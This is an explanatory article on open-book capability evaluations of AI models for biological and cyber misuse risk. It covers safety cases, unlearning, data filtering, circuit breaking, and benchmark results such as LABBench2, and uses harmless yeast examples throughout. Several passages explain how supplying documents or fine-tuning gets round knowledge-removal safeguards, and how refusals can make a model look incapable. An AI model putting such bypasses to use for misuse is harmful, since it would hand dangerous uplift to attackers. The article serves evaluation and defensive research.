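# Open-book dangerous capability evaluations: testing AI models with reference materials supplied

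## What an open-book capability test is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or through a cyberattack. In a closed-book test, the model gets only a question and must answer from what it learned in training. In an open-book test, the evaluator also supplies reference material, such as a laboratory protocol, a research paper, a textbook, a vulnerability report or a searchable knowledge base. A model that does badly on a closed-book test may do well on an open-book one, and much of the method's interest is in what that difference means for misuse.

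Developers run many of these tests on their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them, as do specialist organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, distinguishes three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming (experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials with human participants. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would have had anyway. A chatbot that explains a technique clearly gives little uplift to someone who already owns a good textbook on it.

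Evaluators test safe substitutes for a harmful act rather than the act itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workflow: name an unacceptable outcome, work out a strategy that would lead to it, then design a safe "proxy task" that a model would have to be capable of in order to carry out the strategy. One of the paper's proxies is to find weaknesses in a login system "given a list of relevant information", which is already an open-book task. Another is to score above 50% on a set of questions. Such question sets usually cover *proxy knowledge*, which is related to a dangerous activity but judged safe enough to test openly.

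### From a test score to a claim of safety

A low score can support an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a diamond is safe from a robber in jail because the robber is restricted, whereas it is safe from an infant anywhere because the infant is unable to steal it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, state the condition as the system being unable to cause the harm "even absent any safeguards".

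Developers already reason in roughly this way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that the reports published with new models arguably make inability arguments, if only implicitly. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, companies and government institutes regularly cite capability results in these reports to support claims about risk, but differ widely in the details they give. Meta's case for releasing a coding model, in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), is typical. The model scored no higher than comparable open models on chemical and biological tests, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. This comparison does not demonstrate inability, since it could hold even if every model compared were dangerous.

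On three of the biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), any response that doesn't exactly match the reference answer is marked wrong, including a refusal. A model that refuses to answer therefore gets the same score as one that can't, so a low score may not mean that the model lacks the capability.

Goemans and colleagues start from a specific cyberattack risk, such as that the model might raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding vulnerabilities. They choose a set of practice exercises as a proxy, determine the score an apprentice would reach, and check that the model stays below it. The conclusion that the model cannot help in this way also depends on the claim that both the exercises and the test conditions represent the real situation. That claim is doubtful if the real attacker has a web browser and a folder of documents and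 the tested model had neither. They therefore count a browser among the tools that thorough testing would add. They also concede that a nation state may hold better material than any evaluator can get, such as a private database of vulnerabilities.

### Why evaluators supply the references

Someone who wants to misuse a model can download a paper, paste it into the conversation and ask the model to explain the difficult step. A test of recall alone may miss what that person could do with both the model and the paper.

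The problem is especially serious when a developer tries to make a model safe by removing knowledge from it. "Unlearning" methods alter a trained model to remove what it learned about a topic. One such method lowered scores on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge, and left general ability largely intact. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that the lower scores do not show complete or robust removal of the hazardous capability. *UnUnlearning* (2024) goes further, arguing that even perfect removal would not be enough, because a user can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt, and the model then behaves as if it had never lost it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed much the same in models whose training data they had filtered, but they add that a person able to find the text to supply to the model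 could also read it without the model.

### One question under four conditions

Suppose a student boils a litre of sugar broth, takes it off the heat, stirs in dried baker's yeast five minutes later and leaves the flask overnight at 30 °C. In the morning nothing has grown. The test item describes these steps, and the task is to explain why the culture failed. The correct answer is that the broth was still hot enough to kill the yeast.

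In the **question-only** condition, the model is given only the item. It must recall that yeast dies at around 55 to 60 °C, infer that a litre of liquid five minutes off the boil is well above that, and choose this explanation over stale yeast or a dirty flask. Its result over many such items is the *closed-book score*.

An **oracle passage** is a short text that the evaluator supplies because it contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to search. For the yeast item, it might be a paragraph giving the temperature at which yeast dies. The model no longer needs to remember that figure, but it still has to apply it to this particular flask. How much work remains depends on the wording. If the paragraph stated that adding yeast to broth straight off the boil is the most common cause of failed cultures, the model could simply copy the answer. *Answer leakage* occurs when supplied material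 gives away the graded answer in this way, and copying can then pass for capability. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small language models either a passage from their own training data that held the answer or the passage originally paired with the question. It likened the first to a textbook and the second to an answer booklet. Every model scored higher with the second.

A *reference set* is the documents, data or knowledge base that the evaluator makes available during the test. In this example, a larger one could be a 200-page teaching manual, placed whole in the prompt, with the lethal temperature on one page and plausible distractions on others (expired yeast, too much salt, contaminated glassware). The model must find the relevant page and ignore the rest, but it has a large advantage because someone has already picked a manual that contains the answer.

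In the *retrieval condition*, the model must find the relevant material itself, on the web or in a collection. It has to decide what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. The material it finds may be wrong or misleading. For example, a search on yeast and temperature might turn up an American bread recipe that recommends water at "110 degrees" without saying that this is Fahrenheit (about 43 °C). A model that reads it as Celsius will conclude that the hot broth was harmless and look for another cause.

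Web access also creates a new route for leakage, because the source of a test question may be online. For the biology tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI blocked a public protocol website whenever a model could browse. A related fault, *contamination*, occurs when the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. It can inflate a closed-book score, since the model may be recalling the item rather than applying knowledge of biology. OpenAI tried to avoid this in a second test by collecting protocols from experts' own work that had not appeared online.

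The score under any of the last three conditions is an *open-book score*, and the *closed–open gap* is the open-book score minus the closed-book score on the same tasks. The gap should be reported with both scores. A five-point gap could come from a model that went from 10% to 15% because it could make little use of the text, or from one that went from 90% to 95% because it hardly needed the text.

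### The abilities involved

A correct answer about the yeast can draw on five abilities: recalling facts, finding the relevant text, understanding it, applying it to the case at hand, and noticing when a source is wrong or incomplete. How much each ability matters depends on the test condition.

| Ability | Question only | Oracle passage | Larger reference set | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling | The lethal temperature, and how slowly a litre cools | How slowly a litre cools | How slowly a litre cools | The same, and enough biology to choose search terms |
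| Finding | None | None | One page in 200 | The right search, site and page |
| Understanding | The question | The question and a paragraph | The question and several competing pages | The question and pages of any quality |
| Applying | From the temperature to this flask | The same | The same | The same |
| Noticing a bad source | No source to check | Little, if the evaluator checked the passage | Conflicts between pages | The missing unit |

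Recall never disappears entirely, which is easy to forget when a test carries the label "open-book". Application never disappears either, unless the answer leaks.

Comparing a model's scores across conditions can partly separate the five abilities, which a single score cannot do. If a model fails with the question alone and succeeds with the oracle passage, it probably lacked the fact. If it then fails with the whole manual, it had trouble finding the page or ignoring the distractions. If it fails even with the oracle passage, it probably had trouble understanding or applying it. The last ability is the hardest to isolate, because testing it requires a flawed source and most evaluators try to supply good ones. An exception is ProtocolQA, a benchmark in which models must identify errors in biological protocols.

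There is direct evidence that a model can be weak at recall without being equally weak at reading. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they would retain few facts. In closed-book tests, a version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) answered 3.8% of the questions in LAMA, a factual benchmark, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. Yet when models of this kind had a passage to read, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ordinary models' confidence did. Closed-book answering itself involves more than one ability. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that an earlier model, BART, had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about the details it had remembered.

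### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is older than the concern about misuse. It comes from research on question answering between about 2017 and 2020. The models were far weaker than today's, so the scores below don't show what current systems can do, but the experimental designs are still in use.

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a system with one part that fetched five Wikipedia articles and another that picked the answer out of them. They tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions people had written while looking at a particular Wikipedia paragraph. The reading part gave exactly the right answer to 69.5% of questions when it had the right paragraph, and to 49.4% when it had only the right article. When the full system had to search all of Wikipedia, the score fell to 27.1%. Failed searches explain only some of that last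 drop, because the fetched articles contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions. Some of the drop is also an artefact of the dataset, because a question written with one paragraph in view can be ambiguous without it.

A year later, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled their test on the school open-book exam because it tests understanding and application more than memory. Their "book" held 1,326 elementary science facts, and the nearly 6,000 questions generally required knowledge beyond it. One question asks whether jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat would let the most heat through. The book includes the fact that metal conducts heat, but the solver has to know that steel is a metal. Supplying the exact book fact behind each question improved accuracy by only about 5%. Adding the missing piece of common knowledge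 as well brought accuracy to 76%, compared with about 92% for people.

The phrase "closed-book question answering" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer's *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). They compared a model without any outside text to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. Their best model scored 35.2% on Natural Questions, a set drawn from real web queries, against 41.5% for the best system that could look things up. On a second set of web questions it was slightly ahead, at 42.8% to 42.4%. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly tests of trivia, where memory helps most.

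Roberts and colleagues used "open-book" for tests in which the system had to search. They classed answering from an "oracle context", a passage supplied with the question, as reading comprehension, a simpler task. The term is now used more loosely, and O'Brien and colleagues call their test open-book although the prompt already contains the passage with the answer. Two open-book scores may therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

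## Experiments that ask the same questions with and without the source text

When a model answers the same questions with and without a reference text, any change in its score must come from the text. O'Brien and colleagues ran this kind of test on biological proxy knowledge. They also controlled what the models had learned beforehand, which evaluators of commercial models can rarely do.

### Models with a topic missing from their training

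The team trained several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). All had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained the baseline model on unfiltered documents. For the filtered models, it first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged any document that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, 8 or 9% of the total. A weaker filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored nearly half of them.

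Closed-book tests suggest that the filtering worked. On 868 four-option questions from WMDP's biology section, where random guessing would score 25%, the baseline model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered model 35.4%. In a harder format that prevented the models from comparing the options, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. Their averages on four general benchmarks were nearly the same (56.1% and 55.5%). To test whether the filtered models had just had less practice with multiple-choice questions, the team trained the baseline and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the difference between them remained.

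For the open-book comparison, O'Brien and colleagues needed new questions, each tied to a known source. They took 1,000 abstracts from a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP and prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a four-option question from each. In the open-book condition, the abstract served as an oracle passage, which they liken to a search that always returns exactly the right document, with nothing noisy or misleading in it.

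The paper shows the results as a bar chart without printed values. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone. With the abstract, they did much better, scoring only slightly below the baseline model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this gap may arise because models perform best when they combine what they already know with what they read.

The filter therefore removed most of what the models could recall about the topic but left most of their ability to understand text about it. An inability argument based on the closed-book score would fail if the prompt included even one abstract, at least for questions of this type.

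A second defence, *circuit breaking*, did better. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen topic but leaves its processing of other text unchanged. The model then handles that topic badly even if the user supplies the information.

Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. Circuit breaking had only minor effects on general benchmarks, so these models can still read, but something interferes when the subject is biological threats. An evaluator should therefore treat the low open-book score as evidence about a safeguard, much like a refusal, and be cautious about using it in an inability argument. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) combined with supplied text.

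The experiment covers only one topic and one question format, and it uses small models that were not trained to follow instructions. A stronger model would probably extract at least as much from an abstract, but that is a guess about general reading ability that the experiment does not test.

### What the abstract questions measure

O'Brien and colleagues describe their 1,000 questions in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, experts should be able to answer the questions unaided, while non-experts should find them hard unaided but "trivial" with the abstract. The prompt given to Claude, printed in the appendix, asks for a challenging question for a PhD-level open-book test, one that needs deep understanding and solid background knowledge even though the paper contains the answer.

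Questions about a supplied text differ in how much outside knowledge they require. Suppose an abstract reports that sourdough starters refrigerated for a month lost most of their yeast but kept most of their lactic acid bacteria. An easy question would ask which microbe declines more in a refrigerated starter, which anyone who can read the abstract can answer. A harder question would ask what sort of loaf a baker should expect from using the starter straight out of the refrigerator. Predicting a dense, sour loaf requires knowing that yeast produces the gas that makes bread rise and that the bacteria produce acid, neither of which is in the abstract.

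An easy question tests whether a model can find a sentence in the supplied text and match it to an answer option, so the text always contains the answer. A harder question also tests whether the model can recall background facts and apply them to a new case. This difference is important for a model trained on filtered data, because the filter may have removed those background facts.

Most of the questions Claude wrote were probably easy ones, whatever the prompt asked for. If they had depended heavily on specialist background, the filtered models should have stayed well behind the baseline even with the abstract, but they nearly caught up. The questions may also have needed background knowledge, but only general biology that the filter mostly left in. Giving the questions and abstracts to people with no training in biology would help settle this. If they scored close to 100%, the main text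 would be right.

Easy questions suit a test of whether a defence stops a model from using supplied text. If a model fails to repeat an answer that is plainly on the page, the defence has had a strong effect. Success means much less, because the model only has to copy the answer. The same questions are therefore rather informative about circuit breaking but only weakly informative about how capable the filtered models are when given a paper.

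Easy oracle questions also push open-book scores towards 100%. If the abstract states every answer, a model that can only match sentences and one that can reason like a trained biologist might both score 97%, because the questions don't require reasoning. When open-book scores are all close to 100%, the gap between closed-book and open-book scores is roughly 100% minus the closed-book score, so it adds almost no information beyond the closed-book score itself.

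The main text also requires questions that non-experts find hard without the abstract, and these will tend to produce low closed-book scores in a model that lacks knowledge of the topic. Selecting questions that are hard without the text and trivial with it therefore builds in a large gap before any model is tested. Comparing models is still useful, since they all faced the same questions, but the absolute size of the gap depends as much on how Claude wrote the questions as on the models.

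### The arithmetic of the gap

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses, and there are more of them in the closed-book condition, where the model has more to guess about. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to some share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. The share it gets right, *p*, is then

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

Solving for *s* gives the score corrected for guessing:

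*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Suppose a model scores 40% closed-book and 85% open-book on 1,000 questions with four options each. Correcting for guessing changes the closed-book score to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%, and the open-book score to (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75, or 80%. Without the text, the model answered 200 questions correctly without guessing and got 200 of the other 800 right by luck. With the text, it answered 800 correctly without guessing and got 50 of the other 200 right by luck. The raw gap of 45 points understated the real difference of 60.

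On the 868 biology questions, the correction lowers the baseline's score from 43.0% to 24.0% and the strongly filtered model's from 35.4% to 13.8%. The raw scores differ by less than eight points, but the corrected scores indicate that filtering removed more than two-fifths of the model's apparent knowledge. In the harder format, the filtered model's corrected score is slightly below zero, which means only that it did a little worse than expected from random guessing.

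The formula fails when a model can guess better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Someone who did this without reading the questions would have a corrected score of 28%, none of which would reflect knowledge. The team therefore based its closed-book comparison on a subset that excluded every question three other language models could answer from the options alone. When they prompted Claude to write the new open-book questions, they specified which letter should be correct and asked it not to make the correct option the longest.

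A second calculation deals with the fact that a model with a high closed-book score has little left to gain. The *normalised gain* divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible. With *C* for the closed-book score and *O* for the open-book score, it is

(*O* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

For the invented scores above, the normalised gain is (0.85 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.75. With the text, the score rose by three-quarters of the distance to a perfect score. Using the corrected scores gives (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80, which is also 0.75. The two values match because correcting for guessing divides the numerator and denominator by the same number, 1 − 1/*k*. An evaluator who reports normalised gain can therefore skip the correction if both conditions offer the same number of options.

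Normalised gain is about 0.06 for the rise from 10% to 15% mentioned earlier, and 0.5 for the rise from 90% to 95%. It becomes unstable when the score without the text is already close to 100%. If a model gets 96 of 100 questions right without the text, one more correct answer changes the normalised gain by 0.25. It is also a net figure, so if a text helps with 30 questions and misleads the model on ten that it would otherwise have got right, the gain reflects only the difference of 20. Publishing results question by question would show both effects.

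### When the answer was never in the training data

O'Brien and colleagues varied their models' training data and kept the questions fixed. *NanoKnow* varied the questions instead. It used eight versions of nanochat, a family of small language models whose entire training text is public. Its researchers searched that text for the answers to two sets of general-knowledge questions and sorted the questions by whether the models had a chance to learn the answers in training. They could then compare results on the two groups of questions with and without a passage supplied.

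The clearest comparison tested a version with 1.9 billion parameters on SQuAD, the question set based on Wikipedia paragraphs. The model answered in its own words, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected phrase. When the training text had included the answer, the model scored 11.4% closed-book and 67.2% with the original paragraph. When the training text had not included it, the model scored 1.5% closed-book and 55.4% with the paragraph.

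Supplying the paragraph therefore raised the model's accuracy from almost zero to more than half on facts it had apparently never seen. This agrees with the *Deep Ignorance* result, in a different family of models and without any filtering. Yet even with the answer in the paragraph, the model scored about 12 points higher on facts it had seen before. When another language model graded the answers more leniently, the gap shrank to about five points (73.6% against 68.8%). Some of the gap under the stricter method may come from wording, since a model that has seen a name before might be more likely to reproduce it in the expected form.

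The two groups in this comparison contain different questions, and questions about facts missing from a very large collection of educational web pages may be harder for other reasons, such as obscurity or bad phrasing. Some of the difference might therefore remain even for a model trained on all the relevant facts. The filtering experiment avoids this problem because the filtered and baseline models answered the same 1,000 questions.

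Accuracy depended on how often an answer appeared in the training data, as well as on whether it appeared at all. In closed-book tests, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers the researchers found in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers they found in one to five. Accuracy also rose with frequency when the models had a passage, but more slowly. The passage made up for much, but not all, of the disadvantage on answers the models had rarely seen.

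The researchers then added irrelevant passages, which an oracle test leaves out. These were the highest-ranked search results for the question that didn't contain the answer. One of the 1.9-billion-parameter models scored 22.6% closed-book on Natural Questions and 49.2% with only the passage that held the answer. Adding one irrelevant passage between the answer and the question lowered the score to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%, which removed over two-fifths of the gain from the answer passage. With an irrelevant passage and no answer passage, the model scored 19.4%, lower than with no text at all. The model did worst when the answer sat between irrelevant passages.

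These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may be much harder to distract. Still, the result is a reason to treat an oracle score as roughly the best case for a given model and text. Someone misusing a model will usually have documents of varying relevance, and the model could score much lower with those.

*NanoKnow* also suggests that smaller models benefit more from supplied text than larger ones do, but that conclusion depends on measuring the benefit as a ratio. On Natural Questions, a passage multiplied the average score of the smallest models by 2.4 and that of the largest by 1.9. The best of the smallest models went from 1.4% to 2.3%, while the best of the largest went from 28.3% to 52.8%, which are normalised gains of about 0.01 and 0.34. The smallest models could hardly use the text, and their ratio is higher only because their scores without it were so close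 to zero.

### Models trained to read rather than recall

A third design keeps the training documents but removes the names in them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* used software to replace the names of people, places, organisations, products and other entities with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" might become "PERSON74 was born in LOCATION12". Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what but can't connect the events to a real person. The software left numbers and dates unchanged, and it missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names.

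For each knowledgeless model, the researchers trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same documents, but with the names left in. The pairs ranged from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained both models further on each benchmark's practice questions. During testing, software replaced the names in the questions and passages given to the knowledgeless model and put the real names back into its answers.

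The table below shows the SQuAD results alongside those from *NanoKnow*. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The scores need no correction for guessing because the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

| Model | Closed-book | With the passage | Gap (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 561 million parameters (*NanoKnow*) | 0.2% | 8.1% | 7.9 | 0.08 |
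| nanochat, 2.2 billion (*NanoKnow*) | 22.8% | 77.9% | 55.1 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary model, 3 billion (*Knowledgeless Language Models*) | 39.7% | 50.5% | 10.8 | 0.18 |
| Knowledgeless model, 3 billion (*Knowledgeless Language Models*) | 1.9% | 53.9% | 52.0 | 0.53 |

Comparing scores between the two studies would be unreliable. The nanochat rows cover only questions whose answers were in the training text, and a language model graded the responses. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model was trained mostly on Wikipedia, on which SQuAD is based, and also on SQuAD questions. This may explain its unusually high closed-book score.

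The comparison is useful within the pair of 3-billion-parameter models, though. Their scores differ by only 3.4 points when the passage is supplied, but the gaps between their open-book and closed-book scores are 10.8 and 52.0 points. Nearly all of the difference between the gaps comes from the closed-book scores. An evaluator who took a large gap as a sign of greater capability would rank the knowledgeless model far above the other, even though someone who had the passage would get almost the same help from either. Normalised gain narrows the disparity without removing it. The open-book score is the first figure to look at when assessing what a model can do with documents, and the gap helps to explain that score.

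The researchers also varied how many of the detected names they replaced. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, replacing none, half, three-quarters and all of them gave closed-book averages of 34.1%, 20.9%, 9.0% and 2.9%. Average scores on factual tasks with a passage rose from 43.1% to 44.5%, 47.3% and 48.1%. Other ways of disturbing the training text, such as masking random words, produced only marginal improvements. The missing names therefore probably caused the shift. Continuing an ordinary model's training on text without names was much less effective, lowering its closed-book average only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

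The knowledgeless models kept their lead when they were given search results instead of an oracle passage. A 1.7-billion-parameter version given the results of a keyword search over Wikipedia scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, against 35.7 for its twin. It declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the twin. Its lead was larger when the search missed the passage with the answer (8.4 points) than when the search found it (3.3 points). In another test, the models could choose whether to search. The knowledgeless one searched on 56% of the questions and its twin on 41%, and the knowledgeless one gave fewer answers that the evidence did not support. A model that recalls almost nothing can therefore still use a search tool well, so a low closed-book score gives little reason to expect that a model will use one badly.

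The claim that these models are *better* readers is less certain. Some of their advantage might come from the placeholders. A placeholder such as PERSON74 marks its entry as a person, so a "who" question may have only two or three candidate answers in the passage. When the researchers tested a knowledgeless model on ordinary text, its score on FEVER, a benchmark for judging whether evidence supports a claim, fell from 93.8 to 89.6, which suggests that the placeholders helped somewhat. They did not run this test on SQuAD, where the effect could be larger. The models were also trained on no more than 20 billion tokens, and the paper leaves open whether the same pattern would hold for models trained on trillions.

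Neither *NanoKnow* nor *Knowledgeless Language Models* tests dangerous content. Their factual questions are mostly about who, where and when, and the answers are names or short phrases. A technical statement such as "baker's yeast dies at around 55 to 60 °C" contains no person, place or organisation for the software to replace, so a knowledgeless model could learn it as easily as any other model. The near-total loss of recall in these experiments is a loss of facts attached to names, and a model with that loss could still retain a great deal about how to culture yeast.

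## Biology tasks that supply a figure, a whole paper, a protocol or nothing

The experiments in the previous section used small models. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models on *LABBench2*, a benchmark of more than 1,900 tasks from everyday biology research, such as reading a results table or finding the fault in a protocol. In several hundred of these tasks, the researchers kept the problem the same and varied only the material supplied, so a difference in a model's score should come from the material.

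### One figure, three conditions

The benchmark includes 101 questions about scientific figures and 100 about tables, each in three forms. Suppose a paper on baking has a chart of how far dough rose at six temperatures, and the question is which temperature produced the greatest rise. The image form supplies only the chart. The paper form supplies the full PDF, so the model has to pick out the right chart. The retrieval form supplies neither, so the model must find both the paper and the chart. These forms match the oracle, reference-set and retrieval conditions of the yeast example. If the evaluator switches off web search, the retrieval form becomes a closed-book test.

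Biologists who held or were completing PhDs wrote the questions. Their instructions required questions that could be answered only from the chosen figure or table, not from the paper's main text. Models answer in their own words, whereas an earlier version, LAB-Bench, used multiple choice. This change is one reason that models score 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2.

The next table gives the best score in each condition from *LABBench2*, the public leaderboard maintained by Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark. According to the company's *Benchmarks*, the leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, so newer models are missing.

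| Material supplied | Figure questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Full PDF | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) |
| No document | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

Laurent and colleagues conclude that the largest drops occur when a model must identify the right source and then locate a particular item inside a long document. GPT-5.2's figure scores support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The model answered 67 questions correctly when given the image, 65 when it had to find the figure in the PDF, and 43 when it was given no document and had to find the paper itself. The comparison for tables is rougher because no single model scored best in all three conditions, but the larger drop again came when the document was missing.

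Finding the material is the main difficulty with tables, since the best model got only five of 100 wrong when given the image. Reading the chart was the bigger problem for GPT-5.2 with figures, since it got 34 wrong with the image supplied and lost another 24 when it had to find the image.

Newer models still have difficulty using supplied documents correctly. *GDP.pdf* tested 17 frontier models on 100 items based on professional PDF documents. As of July 2026, the best model had passed 30.7% of them, and common errors included misaligned tables, misread charts and skipped footnotes. This figure isn't comparable with the scores above because the pass mark is strict and the documents are not about biology.

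### Scores with and without tools

Laurent and colleagues ran each model alone and with tools, mainly web search and code execution. The table below gives the average over the whole benchmark and the results of two tasks in which the model always has the document. The figures for those tasks come from Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)* and *ProtocolQA2*. Each cell lists the score without tools first.

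| Model | Whole benchmark | Tables, PDF supplied | Protocol errors, protocol supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% → 60.9% | 76% → 84% | 36.0% → 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% → 58.3% | 82% → 80% | 47.2% → 50.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 56.4% | 88% → 88% | 53.6% → 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% → 51.9% | 81% → 88% | 53.6% → 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% → 47.1% | 75% → 85% | 32.8% → 51.2% |

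The average gain from tools is about 19 points over the whole benchmark, but only 5 points on tables with the PDF and 8 on protocols. Tools help most when the model lacks the material. The sizes of these gains are less certain because the runs with tools also used high reasoning effort, which may account for some of the improvement. The whole-benchmark averages with tools also omit one of the 15 sets of tasks.

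Models can sometimes find the material they need when none is supplied. On questions about the text of documents they weren't given, the best scores were 85.1% for research papers, 90.9% for patents and 93.3% for clinical trials. The best score was 36.8% when the answer was in a paper's supplementary files and 45.3% when it was in a specialist database. Laurent and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty with supplementary files comes from the variety of file types, from spreadsheets to images. A model may well find the right paper, then, but fail to extract the answer.

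### Sequences in the prompt, in a file or missing

In a similar comparison, the researchers used 20 templates to generate 400 questions about biological sequences. One type asks for the share of a DNA sequence made up of the letters G and C. Depending on the condition, the sequence is in the prompt, in a separate file, or not supplied.

Models generally did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file. But on a harder set of tasks about *cloning*, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying the result, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a file when they had tools. The sequences in these tasks often run to 3,000 letters or more, and one wrong letter can spoil the answer. A program can read them exactly from a file, whereas a model working from the prompt may have to copy them out. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with files were artificially low because its programming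 interface didn't accept the right file types.

GPT-5.2 scored very poorly when it had to obtain the sequence itself. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* reports an independent re-run of parts of the benchmark in June 2026 and lists the original scores beside the new ones. With neither the sequence nor any tools, the model scored 9.5% originally and 11.5% in the re-run. On the database questions without tools, it scored 7.0% originally and 5.8% in the re-run. These closed-book scores suggest that GPT-5.2 could recall little of what the questions required.

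### A formula for retrieval

A model without the document can succeed in two ways. It can find the source and use it correctly, or it can fail to find the source and answer from memory. The overall success rate is

P(success) = P(find) × P(use if found) + P(not find) × P(recall)

Suppose, with invented values, that a model has a 0.5 chance of finding the source, a 0.8 chance of answering correctly once it has found it, and a 0.2 chance of answering correctly from memory if it hasn't. Its success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Out of 100 questions, it answers 40 correctly using the source and 10 from memory. Pasting the right paper into the prompt raises P(find) to 1 and the success rate to 0.80, although the model hasn't changed.

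The formula is exact if "use" is the model's success rate on the questions for which it found the source, and "recall" is its success rate on the rest. Evaluators rarely know those rates, so they would have to substitute the score with the PDF for the first and the closed-book score for the second. Because both scores are averages over all the questions, this substitution assumes *independence*, meaning that whether the model finds a source is unrelated to how easily it could answer the question with or without that source.

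This assumption is often doubtful, because famous papers are easier both to find and to remember. If all 20 of the questions the model can answer from memory are about papers it also finds, memory adds nothing on the other 50, and the success rate is 0.40 instead of 0.50. Using the closed-book score also assumes that a failed search does no harm, but *NanoKnow* found that an irrelevant passage could lower accuracy below the closed-book level.

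With those cautions, the formula gives a rough diagnosis of GPT-5.2's results on the figure questions. Rearranged, it is

P(find) = (P(success) − P(recall)) / (P(use if found) − P(recall))

The model scored 0.426 without the document and 0.644 with the PDF. If recall is 0.07, as on the database questions, P(find) is 0.62. But GPT-5.2 with tools scored 81.5% on questions about the text of papers, which it could hardly have done without finding about 80% of the papers. The two sets use different papers, so chance or difficulty may be part of the reason for the discrepancy. The model may also have found many of the right papers but could not see the figure, for instance because its search tool returned the text without the images. In that case, the score with the PDF overstates how well the model uses a paper it finds itself.

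### Protocols with a planted error

In protocol troubleshooting tasks, the model is always given a protocol that contains an error. ProtocolQA2, LABBench2's successor to the ProtocolQA benchmark, has 125 items. A biologist writes each one by introducing an error into a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would clearly make the experiment fail. The biologist then describes the failed result and asks what caused it. Each item ends with an instruction to name a single important error, because models tend to suggest several changes.

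For a harmless item, the writer could take a protocol for growing yeast, change "cool the broth to 30 °C" to "cool the broth to 70 °C", and state in the question that the broth was still clear the next morning. Such an item has no closed-book version, and so no closed–open gap, because the error exists only in the protocol.

A model can solve the yeast item by knowing what temperatures yeast survives, or by remembering the original protocol or finding it online and comparing the two versions. Some items in ProtocolQA2 use unpublished protocols that the experts contributed. Laurent and colleagues don't say why, but using an unpublished protocol should prevent this comparison, as OpenAI tried to do by blocking a protocol website. Other items use public protocols, where memory could still help, and separate scores for the two kinds of item would show how much.

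Gemini 3 Pro with tools scored highest, at 61.6%, so it missed more than a third of the errors despite having the whole protocol. Small differences between models mean little, because GPT-5.2 scored 41.6% in the original run and 44.7% in the independent one, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The 18-point gain that Claude Opus 4.5 made with tools is also doubtful, because it scored 48.4% without tools and 31.4% with them in entries that Edison Scientific marks as retries, though these may cover only some of the items.

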